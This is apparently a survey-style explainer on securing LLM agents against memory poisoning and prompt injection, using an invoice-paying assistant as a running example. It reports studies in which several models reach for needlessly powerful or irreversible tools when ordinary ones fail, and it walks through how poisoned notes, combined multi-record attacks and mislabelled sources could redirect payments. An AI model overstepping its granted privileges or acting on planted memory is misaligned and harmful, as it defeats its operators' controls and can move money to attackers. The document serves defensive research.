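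Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoned memory, so none of this measures protection against it. Their procedure also starts each task with an empty shadow memory. If the assistant saved the stranger's account number last Friday, this Friday's record wouldn't show that the number came from an unsolicited email, and the transfer might look routine. A shadow memory that lasted between sessions could keep that information, but attackers could try to poison it too.

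### Records that pass one at a time

The defences described so far mostly assume that an attack depends on one bad record. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also tests attacks that don't. Its 1,227 cases include single false records, sets of records that do harm only in combination, and records that stay inactive until a particular occasion. In a combined attack, the invoice assistant might record one week that the merchant has a separate account for large orders, another week that payments to that account clear faster, and in a third week the account number.

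The researchers ran ten models with three forms of memory and counted an attack as successful when the agent's later response matched the attacker's aim. The table gives average results, in per cent, for some of the defences.

| Defence | Harmless tasks correct | All attacks | Single record | Several records | Waiting for an occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.40 | 62.55 | 45.37 | 51.73 | 76.72 |
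| Retrieval weighted by source reliability | 93.98 | 52.42 | 43.70 | 17.04 | 71.79 |
| Consistency check at writing | 93.71 | 20.09 | 4.77 | 22.54 | 27.80 |
| Language model as judge at writing | 93.81 | 17.84 | 12.11 | 22.42 | 19.23 |
| Filter for unusual entries | 94.02 | 43.39 | 41.07 | 20.41 | 54.07 |
| Combined defence | 93.77 | 10.70 | 3.94 | 11.64 | 14.16 |

With the consistency check, attacks that used a single record succeeded about a tenth as often as before. Attacks that used a set of records fell less, to somewhat under half their former success rate, because the check examines each record as it arrives, before the harmful combination exists. Weighting records by source barely affected single-record attacks but cut the success rate of attacks that used sets by two-thirds.

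Retrieval explains much of this difference. A set works only if the agent retrieves all its parts. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent retrieves each of three parts 80% of the time, independently of the others. It then retrieves all three about 51% of the time (0.8^3). If lower trust reduces each part's rate to 50%, the agent retrieves all three only 12.5% of the time, but it would still retrieve a single record half the time.

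To confirm that the parts worked together, Gao and colleagues removed records from the retrieved set and measured how far the response changed. If Δ_i is the change from removing record i alone and Δ_ij the change from removing i and j together, their interaction measure is

Ω_ij = Δ_i + Δ_j − Δ_ij

When an attack needs both records, removing either one stops it. Counting a stopped attack as 1, Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. When the records are copies of each other, removing only one changes nothing, and Ω is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Ω averaged 0.176 across the sets in the benchmark. Removing the whole set turned 88.9% of the poisoned responses back into clean ones.

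The combined defence checks entries when they are written, filters out unusual ones and weights the rest at retrieval. It reduced accuracy very little, and 10.70% of attacks succeeded against it. This result is the best argument for protecting several stages at once, but the test used attacks prepared in advance, with no attacker revising each attempt until it succeeded.

Gao and colleagues did not include AM-Sentry, A-MemGuard or ShadowMem in their comparison, so how well they would perform can only be inferred. AM-Sentry's checklist covers contradictions with existing memories, but the parts of a set needn't contradict anything. A-MemGuard compares several memories, but it has the model reason from each one separately, and a part that is harmless alone will probably lead to harmless reasoning. ShadowMem has the best chance in principle because it evaluates the final action, provided its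 record shows where the account number came from.

Records that each pass a check may still contain signs of an attack. In Gao and colleagues' example of a set, one of the three parts includes the attacker's web address, which a program could check against a list of approved addresses. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, looks for signs of coordination in the entries' metadata, such as their origin, instead of their content. Three notes about a new account from one sender on one day would stand out, though an attacker could spread them over months.

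### When the trusted source is wrong

If a thief takes over the timber merchant's mailbox and uses it to send false bank details, the source label will still correctly give the merchant's address as the origin. The label records how a statement entered the system, but not who wrote it or whether it is true.

The same problem arises with the user, because a label would name her as the source of any text entered by the promotional buttons that Microsoft found. A high trust rating can even help an attacker who has stolen a colleague's password. Under AM-Sentry's middle policy, an instruction in a colleague's email has an origin score of 0.8, which gives it a vulnerability of 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2, and it passes easily. An instruction from an untrusted stranger has a vulnerability of 0.8 and fails.

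Labels are more useful once somebody suspects a problem. If the merchant complains that an invoice is unpaid, the firm can list every note that came from the merchant's mailbox since the change, and every note derived from them. Tracing the derived notes matters because, as *MemoryDojo* warns, hostile content may spread through memory before the agent retrieves it and acts on it. Labels also show when two notes that agree come from the same email and so count as only one piece of evidence.

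To confirm the number, the firm needs evidence from outside the suspect mailbox. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a way to store such evidence with a memory. The system checks how tasks turned out and attaches the result and a confidence score to the memories involved. It then uses this information to rank risky entries lower and retire stale or conflicting ones. In reliability tests without an attacker, MemGuard raised agents' success rate on the WebArena benchmark of web tasks by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points over the strongest earlier method.

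The benefit depends on which outcome the system checks. If it checks the bank's confirmation of the transfer, its confidence in the stranger's account number would rise every Friday, whereas the merchant's next monthly statement, posted to the firm, would lower that confidence because the invoice would still be marked unpaid.

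## Limiting what the agent may do with its tools

Even if a stranger's account number gets past every check on the memory, the program around the model can still block the transfer. It only has to check whether the firm permits this payment, which it can do without detecting that the memory was poisoned.

### How much power a task needs

Limits on an agent's tool use usually start from least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder described this principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), along with complete mediation, which requires a system to check every use of authority, not just the first.

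In 2011, a program called Stowaway tested whether Android apps followed least privilege by comparing the permissions they requested with the calls they made. According to *Ajar* (2026), a large fraction of the apps requested more than they needed. Agents are harder to assess because they choose their calls as they work, whereas an app's code shows in advance which calls it can make. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds that a general-purpose agent takes on very different tasks and reads untrusted content along the way.

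An agent's logs don't show its excess permissions either. If the invoice assistant can pay anyone but has so far paid only real suppliers, its logs contain only legitimate payments. *Ajar* therefore tests a defence on calls that the agent did not make in its normal work, to see which ones the defence would allow.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels. At the joinery firm, these would cover which tools the assistant can see, whether the current step needs the tool it picked, which payee and amount it may enter, how much of a supplier's record a lookup returns, and how much authority it can give another agent.

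### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

An agent often has several tools that could do the same job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick one with no more power than the task requires. They wrote 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare, databases and education. In each scenario, the agent gets a task and six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful, any of which can complete the task. For example, to enrol a student on a course, the agent can use an ordinary registration tool or an administrator's tool that ignores the enrolment rules.

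The agent had up to five turns. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but repeating the call worked. The powerful tools worked on the first call. The researchers counted a failure whenever the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most models were more likely to use administrator access or skip an approval step than to make a change that affected more people than necessary.

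Tool errors caused much of the problem. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. Real tools don't fail on every first call, so these rates probably overstate the problem in normal use. They better indicate what the invoice assistant might do when the bank's connection is unreliable.

General safety training did not reliably reduce agents' use of needlessly powerful tools. AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, cut Ministral-8B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model still used a needlessly powerful tool in 62.5% of scenarios, down from 68.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7% after the same training. Instructing agents to prefer the least powerful tool helped, but less so once the ordinary tools had failed.

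The researchers had more success when they trained models directly on the problem. They showed models worked examples, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for switching too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests. But the training scenarios used ordinary tools that failed once and then worked, so the model may partly have learned to retry after an error.

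*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that reviewers discarded any scenario in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege. A firm can't discard such cases when it sets permissions. For example, permission to read the whole mailbox and permission to read all the accounts each expose something the other does not, so neither is clearly the lesser one.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) examines whether agents choose tools differently when they can see a privilege rating beside each one. It also notes that most work on least privilege for agents enforces limits from outside the model rather than leaving the decision to it.

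### Access to a tool and authority for one call

The invoice assistant needs the transfer tool every Friday, so the firm can't remove it and instead needs a way to allow some transfers and refuse others. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes access to a tool, which determines whether the agent can call it, from authority to make a specific call with specific arguments. Checking the format of the arguments doesn't establish authority, because a thief's account number can also be correctly formatted.

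He examined the public source code of three widely available products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. Developers use the first two to build agents and the third to let agents work with the payment company Stripe. All three control which tools an agent can reach, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that fail.

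LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model named and run it with the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the types of action and the permissions of the access key. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount or customer the model supplies.

To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output requesting that a merchant's payout account be changed to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system, and a similar test worked on LlamaIndex. He did not attack Stripe's live service or examine the code on its servers. He doesn't describe these findings as software flaws, since all three products leave the check to the developer, but a developer who assumes that the framework does it will build a confused deputy.

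His own remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that sits between the model and the tools and runs fixed checks on each proposed call. The tool must be on the policy's list, restricted arguments such as the account must have approved values, and the amount must be a real number below a ceiling. A payment must also carry a key that prevents the same request from going through twice. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

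ScopeGate refused all 48 hostile calls in a prepared set and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for each refusal and try again. An earlier version had accepted an amount with the special value "not a number", which shows how easily a payment rule can miss a case. There is little evidence on how often ScopeGate refuses legitimate calls. It allowed all ten in the main test, but a gate that wrongly refused a fifth of such calls would still allow all ten about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

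The policy must also come from somewhere the model can't influence. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no value in it may derive from a model's output, even when someone drafts the policy in advance. If the assistant compiled the firm's list of approved accounts from its own notes, a poisoned note could put the stranger on the list.

### Rules on tools and arguments

Writing rules by hand works for one payment tool but is laborious for an agent with dozens of tools and a new task every hour. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules and an ordinary program enforces them.

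In Progent, a model uses the user's request and the list of tools to write a policy, a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. One rule might allow an email only if it goes to the firm's accountant. When the agent proposes a call, Progent applies the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

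The request alone rarely contains everything a task needs, so Progent can revise the policy after a tool returns a result. A model proposes the new version. An SMT solver, a program that settles whether a logical statement can be true, then compares it with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update may remove permissions, but one that adds even a single permitted call needs approval from a person or from a rule set up in advance.

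Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many of its users' tasks as before. The 1.0% on AgentDojo came from a demanding test, in which the system approved every request for more permissions, as a careless user might. The first policy without updates reduced the rate to 2.5%.

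These figures exclude two attacks on travel bookings because they only persuade the agent to prefer one legitimate hotel to another. Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the system to relax them. The solver detects the relaxation, but this helps only if someone then rejects it.

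Shi and colleagues tested this weakness with hostile text addressed to the policy writer, again with every request approved. The success rate rose only slightly. However, the attacks came from outside content, and a poisoned memory could do harm without requiring any new permission. Suppose the first policy allows transfers to any account because the bookkeeper asked the assistant to pay whatever was due. A false note could then lead the policy writer to allow payments for the timber merchant only to the stranger's account. The solver would accept this at once, since the new policy allows fewer calls than the old one.

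*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a later design for coding agents that sets an upper limit on the agent's authority before any project text or tool output is available. Hostile text in the project therefore can't influence the limit, but the limit must be based on a prediction of what the task will need. The right payees would be very hard to predict from a request as general as the bookkeeper's.

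In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object both to policies that require a security expert and to using language models for enforcement. MiniScope works with the permissions that online services already offer through OAuth, a standard for giving an app limited access to an account. Some permissions include others. For example, permission to manage a mailbox includes permission to read it. MiniScope uses these relations to arrange the permissions in a hierarchy, then runs an optimisation program to choose a set that covers the task while granting as little access as possible. The agent can act only within that set.

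MiniScope takes the task's tool calls and the service's permissions as input, and it limits access rather than individual payees. If a bank offers one permission for all transfers, MiniScope can't allow a transfer to the merchant while blocking one to the stranger. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* adds that the minimal set of permissions may not be unique. When two sets tie, the choice between exposing the mailbox and exposing the accounts may be arbitrary.

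### Planning without reading the emails

In the designs so far, the same model reads a hostile email and chooses the next tool call. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the two jobs. It builds on a pattern the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another handles untrusted text.

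The planning model receives the user's request but not the content of the emails. It decides which tools to call and how to use the result of each step in the next. For the invoice assistant, the plan might be to find the merchant's latest invoice, extract the amount, look up the merchant's account and schedule the transfer. When a step involves reading an email, a second model with no access to tools extracts the required value. The surrounding program stores that value without showing it to the planning model and checks a security policy before each tool call.

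An email can't add a step to this plan or change the order of the calls, so it can't make the assistant forward the salary list or pay a bill when nobody asked. It can still supply a false amount, because the plan takes that number from the invoice. The account number could be false too if the plan took it from the invoice or from a note. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from, so that the policy can refuse an account number that an outsider supplied.

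The separation is a drawback for tasks that can't be planned in advance, such as "do whatever the accountant's email asks". Shi and colleagues, whose own system competes with CaMeL, say that CaMeL requires changing the agent's internal design and that the agent then completes fewer tasks.

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a system that Microsoft researchers present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses the same pattern but lets the planner see any data that is safe to show it. FIDES gives each piece of data one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists the people who may read it.

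When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter labels, much like the lowest-trust rule for summaries. If the owner, bookkeeper and accountant may read one document but only the owner and bookkeeper may read another, only the owner and bookkeeper may read a summary of both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a follow-up, writes the rule as ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y, where z is derived from x and y, and ⊔ combines their labels.

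Suppose the assistant opens an email from a supplier. The mailbox tool returns the text, and the program labels it untrusted. To keep the planner's context trusted, the program stores the text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. If the planner needs something from the email, it can use an isolated model to extract it into another variable. When the planner proposes a tool call, the program replaces the variable names with the stored values and their labels, then checks the call against the policy.

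A policy for consequential actions can require that only trusted data influenced the call. A policy for confidentiality requires that every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers. This addresses the problem of individually harmless steps that cause harm in sequence, because the restriction on who may read the salary list still applies after the assistant finds it. The assistant can email the list to the accountant but not to a stranger, even though both emails use the same tool.

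Costa and colleagues tested these ideas on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, excluding cases the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly. It also shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it. The averages, calculated from their results, weight the four settings equally.

| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed: average | Tasks completed: bank |
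|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 152 | 84.3 | 98.8 |
| Ordinary | On | 0 | 41.9 | 37.5 |
| Variables, no way to look inside | Off | 0 | 46.5 | 57.4 |
| Variables, no way to look inside | On | 0 | 45.9 | 56.3 |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 60.6 | 65.0 |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50.0 | 52.5 |

With its checks on, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of check, but 34 points fewer than an ordinary agent with no protection. A stronger model narrows the gap. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o. The paper's introduction reports that hiding data reduces performance by only 6.3%, but with GPT-4o the loss was 23.7 points even without policy checks.

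The bank results matter most to the joinery firm, and they are not encouraging. Many of the bank tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, much as an invoice assistant does every Friday. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy correctly blocks the transfer.

The absence of successful attacks also depends on how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels covered every attack in the test. A firm has to label its data without knowing which types attackers will use.

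Persistent memory makes this harder. FIDES normally treats the system prompt and the user's messages as trusted. Hermes copies its stored notes into the system prompt. If a developer added FIDES to such an agent without labeling the notes separately, a poisoned note would count as trusted from the start of the session.

FIDES can also relax its rules when an answer contains very little information. An isolated model might read an email and return only "yes" or "no", which leaves no room for a hidden instruction. A policy can then let the agent act on that answer. This seems reasonable for deciding whether an email contains a meeting request, but less safe for checking whether a supplier has confirmed its new bank details, since a thief would need only a false "yes".

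### A payment policy for the joinery firm

The firm could write its own short policy in which ALLOW sends the payment to the bank, BLOCK refuses it, and HOLD delays it until the bookkeeper has phoned the supplier.

```
For every transfer(supplier, account, amount):

1. If amount is not a number above 0, BLOCK.
2. If amount is above 5,000 and the owner has not signed, HOLD.
3. If any source of account is outside the firm, HOLD.
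4. If every source of account is the accounts ledger
   or the bookkeeper, ALLOW.
5. Otherwise, BLOCK.
```

The program reads the lines in order and stops at the first one that applies. The second line puts the signature rule in the policy instead of the assistant's notes. A false note that the merchant's invoices never need a signature can still mislead the model, but it can't change the policy.

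Suppose the assistant tries to pay the timber merchant £1,840. It has looked up the merchant's confirmed account in the ledger, and the program has recorded the ledger as the source. The amount is valid and below £5,000, and no outsider supplied the account number, so line 4 allows the payment.

Now suppose the assistant takes the account number from its memory instead. The note gives the account ending in 4471, and its label shows that the number came from an attachment to an outside email. The amount is the same, but line 3 now puts the payment on hold. The bookkeeper calls the merchant and learns that it has not changed banks.

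The policy fails if the note has lost that label. At the end of an earlier session, the assistant might have condensed the attachment and the bookkeeper's request into one summary. If the program filed the summary under her name because she had started the session, the account number would appear to come from her. Line 3 would no longer apply, and line 4 would send £1,840 to the stranger, even though every line worked as written.

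A blank label would be safer than a wrong one, because line 5 would block the payment. But line 5 would also block payments based on genuine notes written before the firm introduced labels.

The firm could compare the account with a list of confirmed accounts, as ScopeGate does, instead of relying on the label. The account ending in 4471 is not on the merchant's list, so the program would hold the payment regardless of the note's label. This works as long as the assistant can't edit the list. Its accounts tool only looks up suppliers, but if the firm later let it update their records, a poisoned note could cause the assistant to add a fraudulent account to the list and then pay it.

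Labels remain useful where no list of approved values is possible, as with the text of an email, but they require the program to track each value separately. If the model reads several emails and then types out an account number itself, the program has to treat the number as untrusted, as it would a mixed summary, and hold back even the payment to the confirmed account. FIDES avoids this by passing values in variables.

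Neither version of the policy checks whether the firm owes the money, so a confirmed supplier who bills twice for the same timber would be paid twice.

### Asking a person to approve

A person who knows the business can detect things that no rule covers. When Shi and colleagues had a human review the first policy and every request for more permissions, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. They assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never allow unrestricted transfers or accept a malicious address. Approving everything gave the 1.0% attack success rate. Real users presumably fall between the two, and the small difference suggests that most of the protection in this test came from the rules.

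The main objection to asking users for approval is that they stop paying attention. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue" and of attackers who talk the user into approving. If the assistant asks about each of the 40 invoices the joinery firm pays a month, the bookkeeper will approve 480 payments a year, nearly all of them genuine, and will soon be approving them out of habit.

Asking less often makes each request more noticeable. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. For the invoice assistant, the program could ask only about new or changed account numbers, which might come up a few times a year. But the firm then depends on the rules for when to ask. A payment that the policy wrongly classifies as routine, such as the one with the lost label, would never reach the bookkeeper.

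*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure not only the attacks prevented but also the burden on users, the calls wrongly refused, and the delays. Without these measurements, a system that asks the user to approve every tool call can look safer than it would be with a tired user.

### Limiting the time, the place and the damage

A credential that expires limits how long an agent, or someone who has stolen its access, can act. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan criticises the common practice of giving an agent every credential its role might need at setup, and argues that nobody can misuse a credential the agent doesn't have. *CreepScope* (2026) examines the authority that remains after an agent has finished using it, and points out that checking each call doesn't ensure that authority stays minimal over time.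 The firm's assistant could receive permission on Friday morning to make transfers and lose it when the session ends.

This would not stop the poisoned payment, because the assistant would make it on Friday morning, during the permitted hours. Short-lived credentials can also expire during a task. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the resulting error might lead some models to choose a more powerful tool, if the firm has left one available.

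A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts the files, programs and network addresses an agent can use. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list it among the standard defences for agents that use tools. It is particularly useful against hostile code. If the currency converter from the earlier example ran in a sandbox without access to the firm's passwords or the assistant's notes, it could neither steal the passwords nor plant a false memory. However, a useful agent needs some access outside the sandbox. The invoice assistant has to reach the bank, and a transfer to the stranger would use the same permitted connection as any other transfer.

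Reversible actions reduce the damage when every other control has failed. The transfer tool could create a draft or wait a day before sending the money, and a deletion tool could move files to a folder the firm can restore them from. The developer has to build this into the tools because models don't reliably choose the reversible option. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios where a temporary change was enough, MiniMax-M2.7 used a tool with lasting effects 52.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 6.6%.

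A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. The timber merchant might not ask about a missing payment for several weeks, long after a one-day hold has expired. A longer hold would catch more errors but would also make the firm late with its genuine bills. Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing the salary list to a stranger.

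## Recording what the agent remembered and did

When the timber merchant asks about its missing money, the owner of the joinery firm will want to know how a stranger's account number got into a transfer. Asking the assistant may not answer that question, because a model's account of what it read or why it acted can be wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) therefore has the program that runs the model write the log and store it where the agent can't edit it.

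An investigator can trace a harmful tool call to its cause only if the log records the source the agent read, the memory it wrote from that source, each later retrieval of that memory, the tool and its arguments, the decision that permitted the call, and the person the agent was acting for.

### A payment traced through six lines

On day 1, a Wednesday, the bookkeeper opens an extra session and asks the assistant to summarise the new emails. The assistant saves a note before the session closes. On day 45, a Friday, the assistant pays the merchant's latest invoice.

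| Line | Day | Event | What the program recorded | Built from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Source read | Attachment to an outside email, giving the timber merchant's account as ending in 4471 | Mailbox tool |
| 2 | 1 | Memory written | Automatic summary saved as note 7, filed under the bookkeeper's name | Line 1 and the bookkeeper's request |
| 3 | 45 | Memory retrieved | Note 7 entered the context window | Line 2 |
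| 4 | 45 | Tool call proposed | Transfer £1,840 to the timber merchant, account ending in 4471 | Account number from line 3, amount from the invoice |
| 5 | 45 | Permission decision | Payment policy: ALLOW, with the bookkeeper as the source of the account number | Line 4 |
| 6 | 45 | Result | Bank confirmed the transfer | Line 5 |

Each line also has a time and names the bookkeeper as the person the assistant was acting for.

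The merchant's next statement lists the invoice as unpaid, so the owner starts at line 6 and works backwards. The account number in the transfer came from note 7, which the assistant wrote on day 1 from an attachment to a stranger's email. Line 5 also shows that the policy allowed the payment because the program had filed note 7 under the bookkeeper's name, although line 2 lists the attachment among the note's inputs. The firm needs to delete the false note and fix the labelling fault.

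The program can link lines 3 and 4 by searching the context window for the account number, which appears only in note 7. This wouldn't work for a false note that the merchant's invoices never need a signature, because no part of that note appears in the transfer. The log would record that the note was in the context, but not whether it changed the decision. *DriftGuard* (2026) addresses this by estimating how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in the agent's behaviour.

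*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that records more about each action. The system logs the call the model proposed separately from the call that ran, along with the policy version, the request a human approver saw, the code versions, and any other agent that asked for the action. It omits the model's reasoning, which varies between model versions and can raise privacy concerns. Some providers may also forbid their customers to log it.

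The record of each approval needs a count of its uses as well as a name. Shah and Kathrotia point out that an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash can use one approval several times. Without a count, the agent might make a £6,200 payment twice when the owner approved it only once.

Many logs would lack line 3. A log of tool calls would include OpenClaw's memory searches, but Hermes loads its notes without a tool call, so its log would include a transfer to an unfamiliar account without showing where the account number came from. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) calls this kind of loading implicit retrieval. Developers can record it by having the surrounding program log each retrieval.

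As with source labels, the program itself has to fill in the source and ignore any source named in the text. Shah and Kathrotia describe an earlier test in which one planted line got past a simple source check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to the call that produced it prevented this.

### When the memory outlasts the log

Suppose the firm keeps its logs for 30 days. On day 45 it still has the lines from days 16 to 45, so it can trace the payment back only to note 7. Lines 1 and 2 are gone, so nobody can tell whether the number came from a stranger, the bookkeeper or the merchant. If the firm discovers the loss only when the merchant's statement arrives on day 75, by then the log starts at day 46 and no longer includes the payment.

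In this example, the log would have to cover the 74 days between the write and its discovery. But a note can stay in use indefinitely, so no fixed retention period is safe. Shah and Kathrotia's rule is to keep the part of the conversation that a memory came from for as long as the memory exists.

The firm should keep the record for some time after deleting the note, since it might delete a note as out of date shortly before the merchant complains. If a summary written on day 40 repeats the account number, the firm has to keep the record of the day 1 email until the summary is also gone. It can still delete old records of sessions that left nothing in memory.

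### Finding the other memories

The same links also lead forwards, from the email to everything the assistant based on it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes how developers can turn a chronological log into a graph in which each source, memory and tool call is a node linked to whatever it influenced. At the joinery firm, part of the graph might look like this.

```
Attachment to an outside email (day 1)
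|-- Note 7: the merchant's account ends in 4471
|   |-- Note 12: how the firm pays timber suppliers (day 20)
|   |   `-- Saved procedure for paying the merchant (day 34)
|   `-- Payment to the account ending in 4471 (day 45)
|       `-- Note 19: the last payment went through
`-- Note 8: the merchant's new phone number
```

Deleting note 7 would leave four suspect memories behind. Three derive from note 7, so following its links would find them. The fourth, note 8, appears only if the search starts at the attachment. It may be the most useful to the thief, because a bookkeeper who phoned the number in it to confirm the new account would reach an accomplice.

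Shang and colleagues assumed this kind of knowledge was available when they cleaned up harmful skills. Like low-trust labels on summaries, the links can flag too much, since note 12 may contain ten sound facts and one false one. In his Help Net Security interview, Idan Habler calls such mixing of trusted and untrusted data "trust laundering" and says it is "incredibly hard to trace". The firm could rebuild note 12 from its other sources instead of losing it.

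*Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses finer links, one for each argument of a tool call. It also gives each value a depth, which counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to it. The depth is 0 if the value came from a trusted source, and otherwise 1 plus the greatest depth among the arguments used to retrieve it.

Suppose the assistant takes a merchant's name from an outside email and uses it to look up an account number in its notes. If the firm treats both the email and the notes as untrusted, the account number has a depth of 2. An account number from the trusted ledger has a depth of 0, even if the assistant looked it up using the name from the email. Agent-Sentry treats any value with an unknown source as hostile. But its graph covers a single run of the agent, so tracing note 7 from day 45 back to day 1 would require linking two graphs.

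### Making changes to the log detectable

Someone with access to the firm's computer might edit line 1 to hide where the number came from. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short value called a hash, and with a good function it is impractical to find a second text with the same hash. If e_i is line i of the log, its hash is

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

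Each hash therefore depends on the current line and, through the previous hash, on every line before it.

A toy example shows how changing one log line affects later hashes. Let H(h, e) be the last two digits of 7h + e, let h_0 be 1, and let three log lines be the numbers 5, 3 and 8. The hashes are 12, 87 and 17. If someone changes the first line from 5 to 6, the hashes become 13, 94 and 66. They can easily restore the second hash to 87 by also changing the second line from 3 to 96. With a real function such as SHA-256, finding a replacement line that restores the original hash is impractical.

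A program checks the log by recomputing the chain from the start. The checker in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) returns the number of lines it checked and the position of the first mismatch.

An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash, and the new chain will pass the check. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, therefore signs the latest hash at intervals or sends it to a separate trusted service. The joinery firm's program could email the latest hash to the accountant every Friday. An intruder on Thursday could still rewrite lines added since the last email without being detected, but changes to older lines would no longer match the emailed hash.

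Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a hash for each batch of events on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. With 100 events per batch, this cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. They recommend this method for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral record-keeper, but consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for a firm checking its own log.

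An intact chain doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an action that never reaches the recorder leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't promise completeness. After an intruder takes over the computer, new lines may be false when they are written. Even an accurate log line, like a source label, doesn't show whether the account it records belongs to the merchant.

### What the recorders cost and caught in tests

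Shah and Kathrotia built recorders for eight points at which information moves through an agent, including reading a source, summarising, writing a memory and calling a tool. They ran the recorders 20,000 times. Seven of the eight had median times between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds, and the one for summaries had a median of 81.6. The records averaged 524 bytes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured similar overhead, a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that chained recording took 93 times as long as adding plain records to a list, but still handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, or one every 22 microseconds. A single model step typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so the delay hardly matters. Checks that need their own model are much slower.

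Ordinary logs make it hard to find the cause of a failure. Shah and Kathrotia report that on Who&When, a collection of failure logs from groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. To test their own records, they created 120 harmless runs and 120 with planted faults, 20 for each of six kinds of fault. In one kind, a document carried a forged source. In another, a memory lost the limits on its use when the system merged it with other memories.

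They compared their records with a log of tool calls and a log in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Log | Faulty runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Originating step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry format | 23.3 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
| Tool calls only | 16.7 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Eight recorders, fixed checks | 91.7 | 0.0 | 91.7 |
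| Eight recorders, full records | 98.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 |

The fixed checks missed only cases in which a summary's paraphrasing had dropped one of the user's restrictions. The links between pieces of content mattered most for tracing. The system found the originating step in 48.3% of faulty runs without those links, 65.0% without the records of approvals and saved model state, and 83.3% without the comparison of texts before and after summarising.

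The comparison favours Shah and Kathrotia's design because they planted the faults at the points it records. They leave open the problem that an attacker might bypass all eight recorders. The design raised no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

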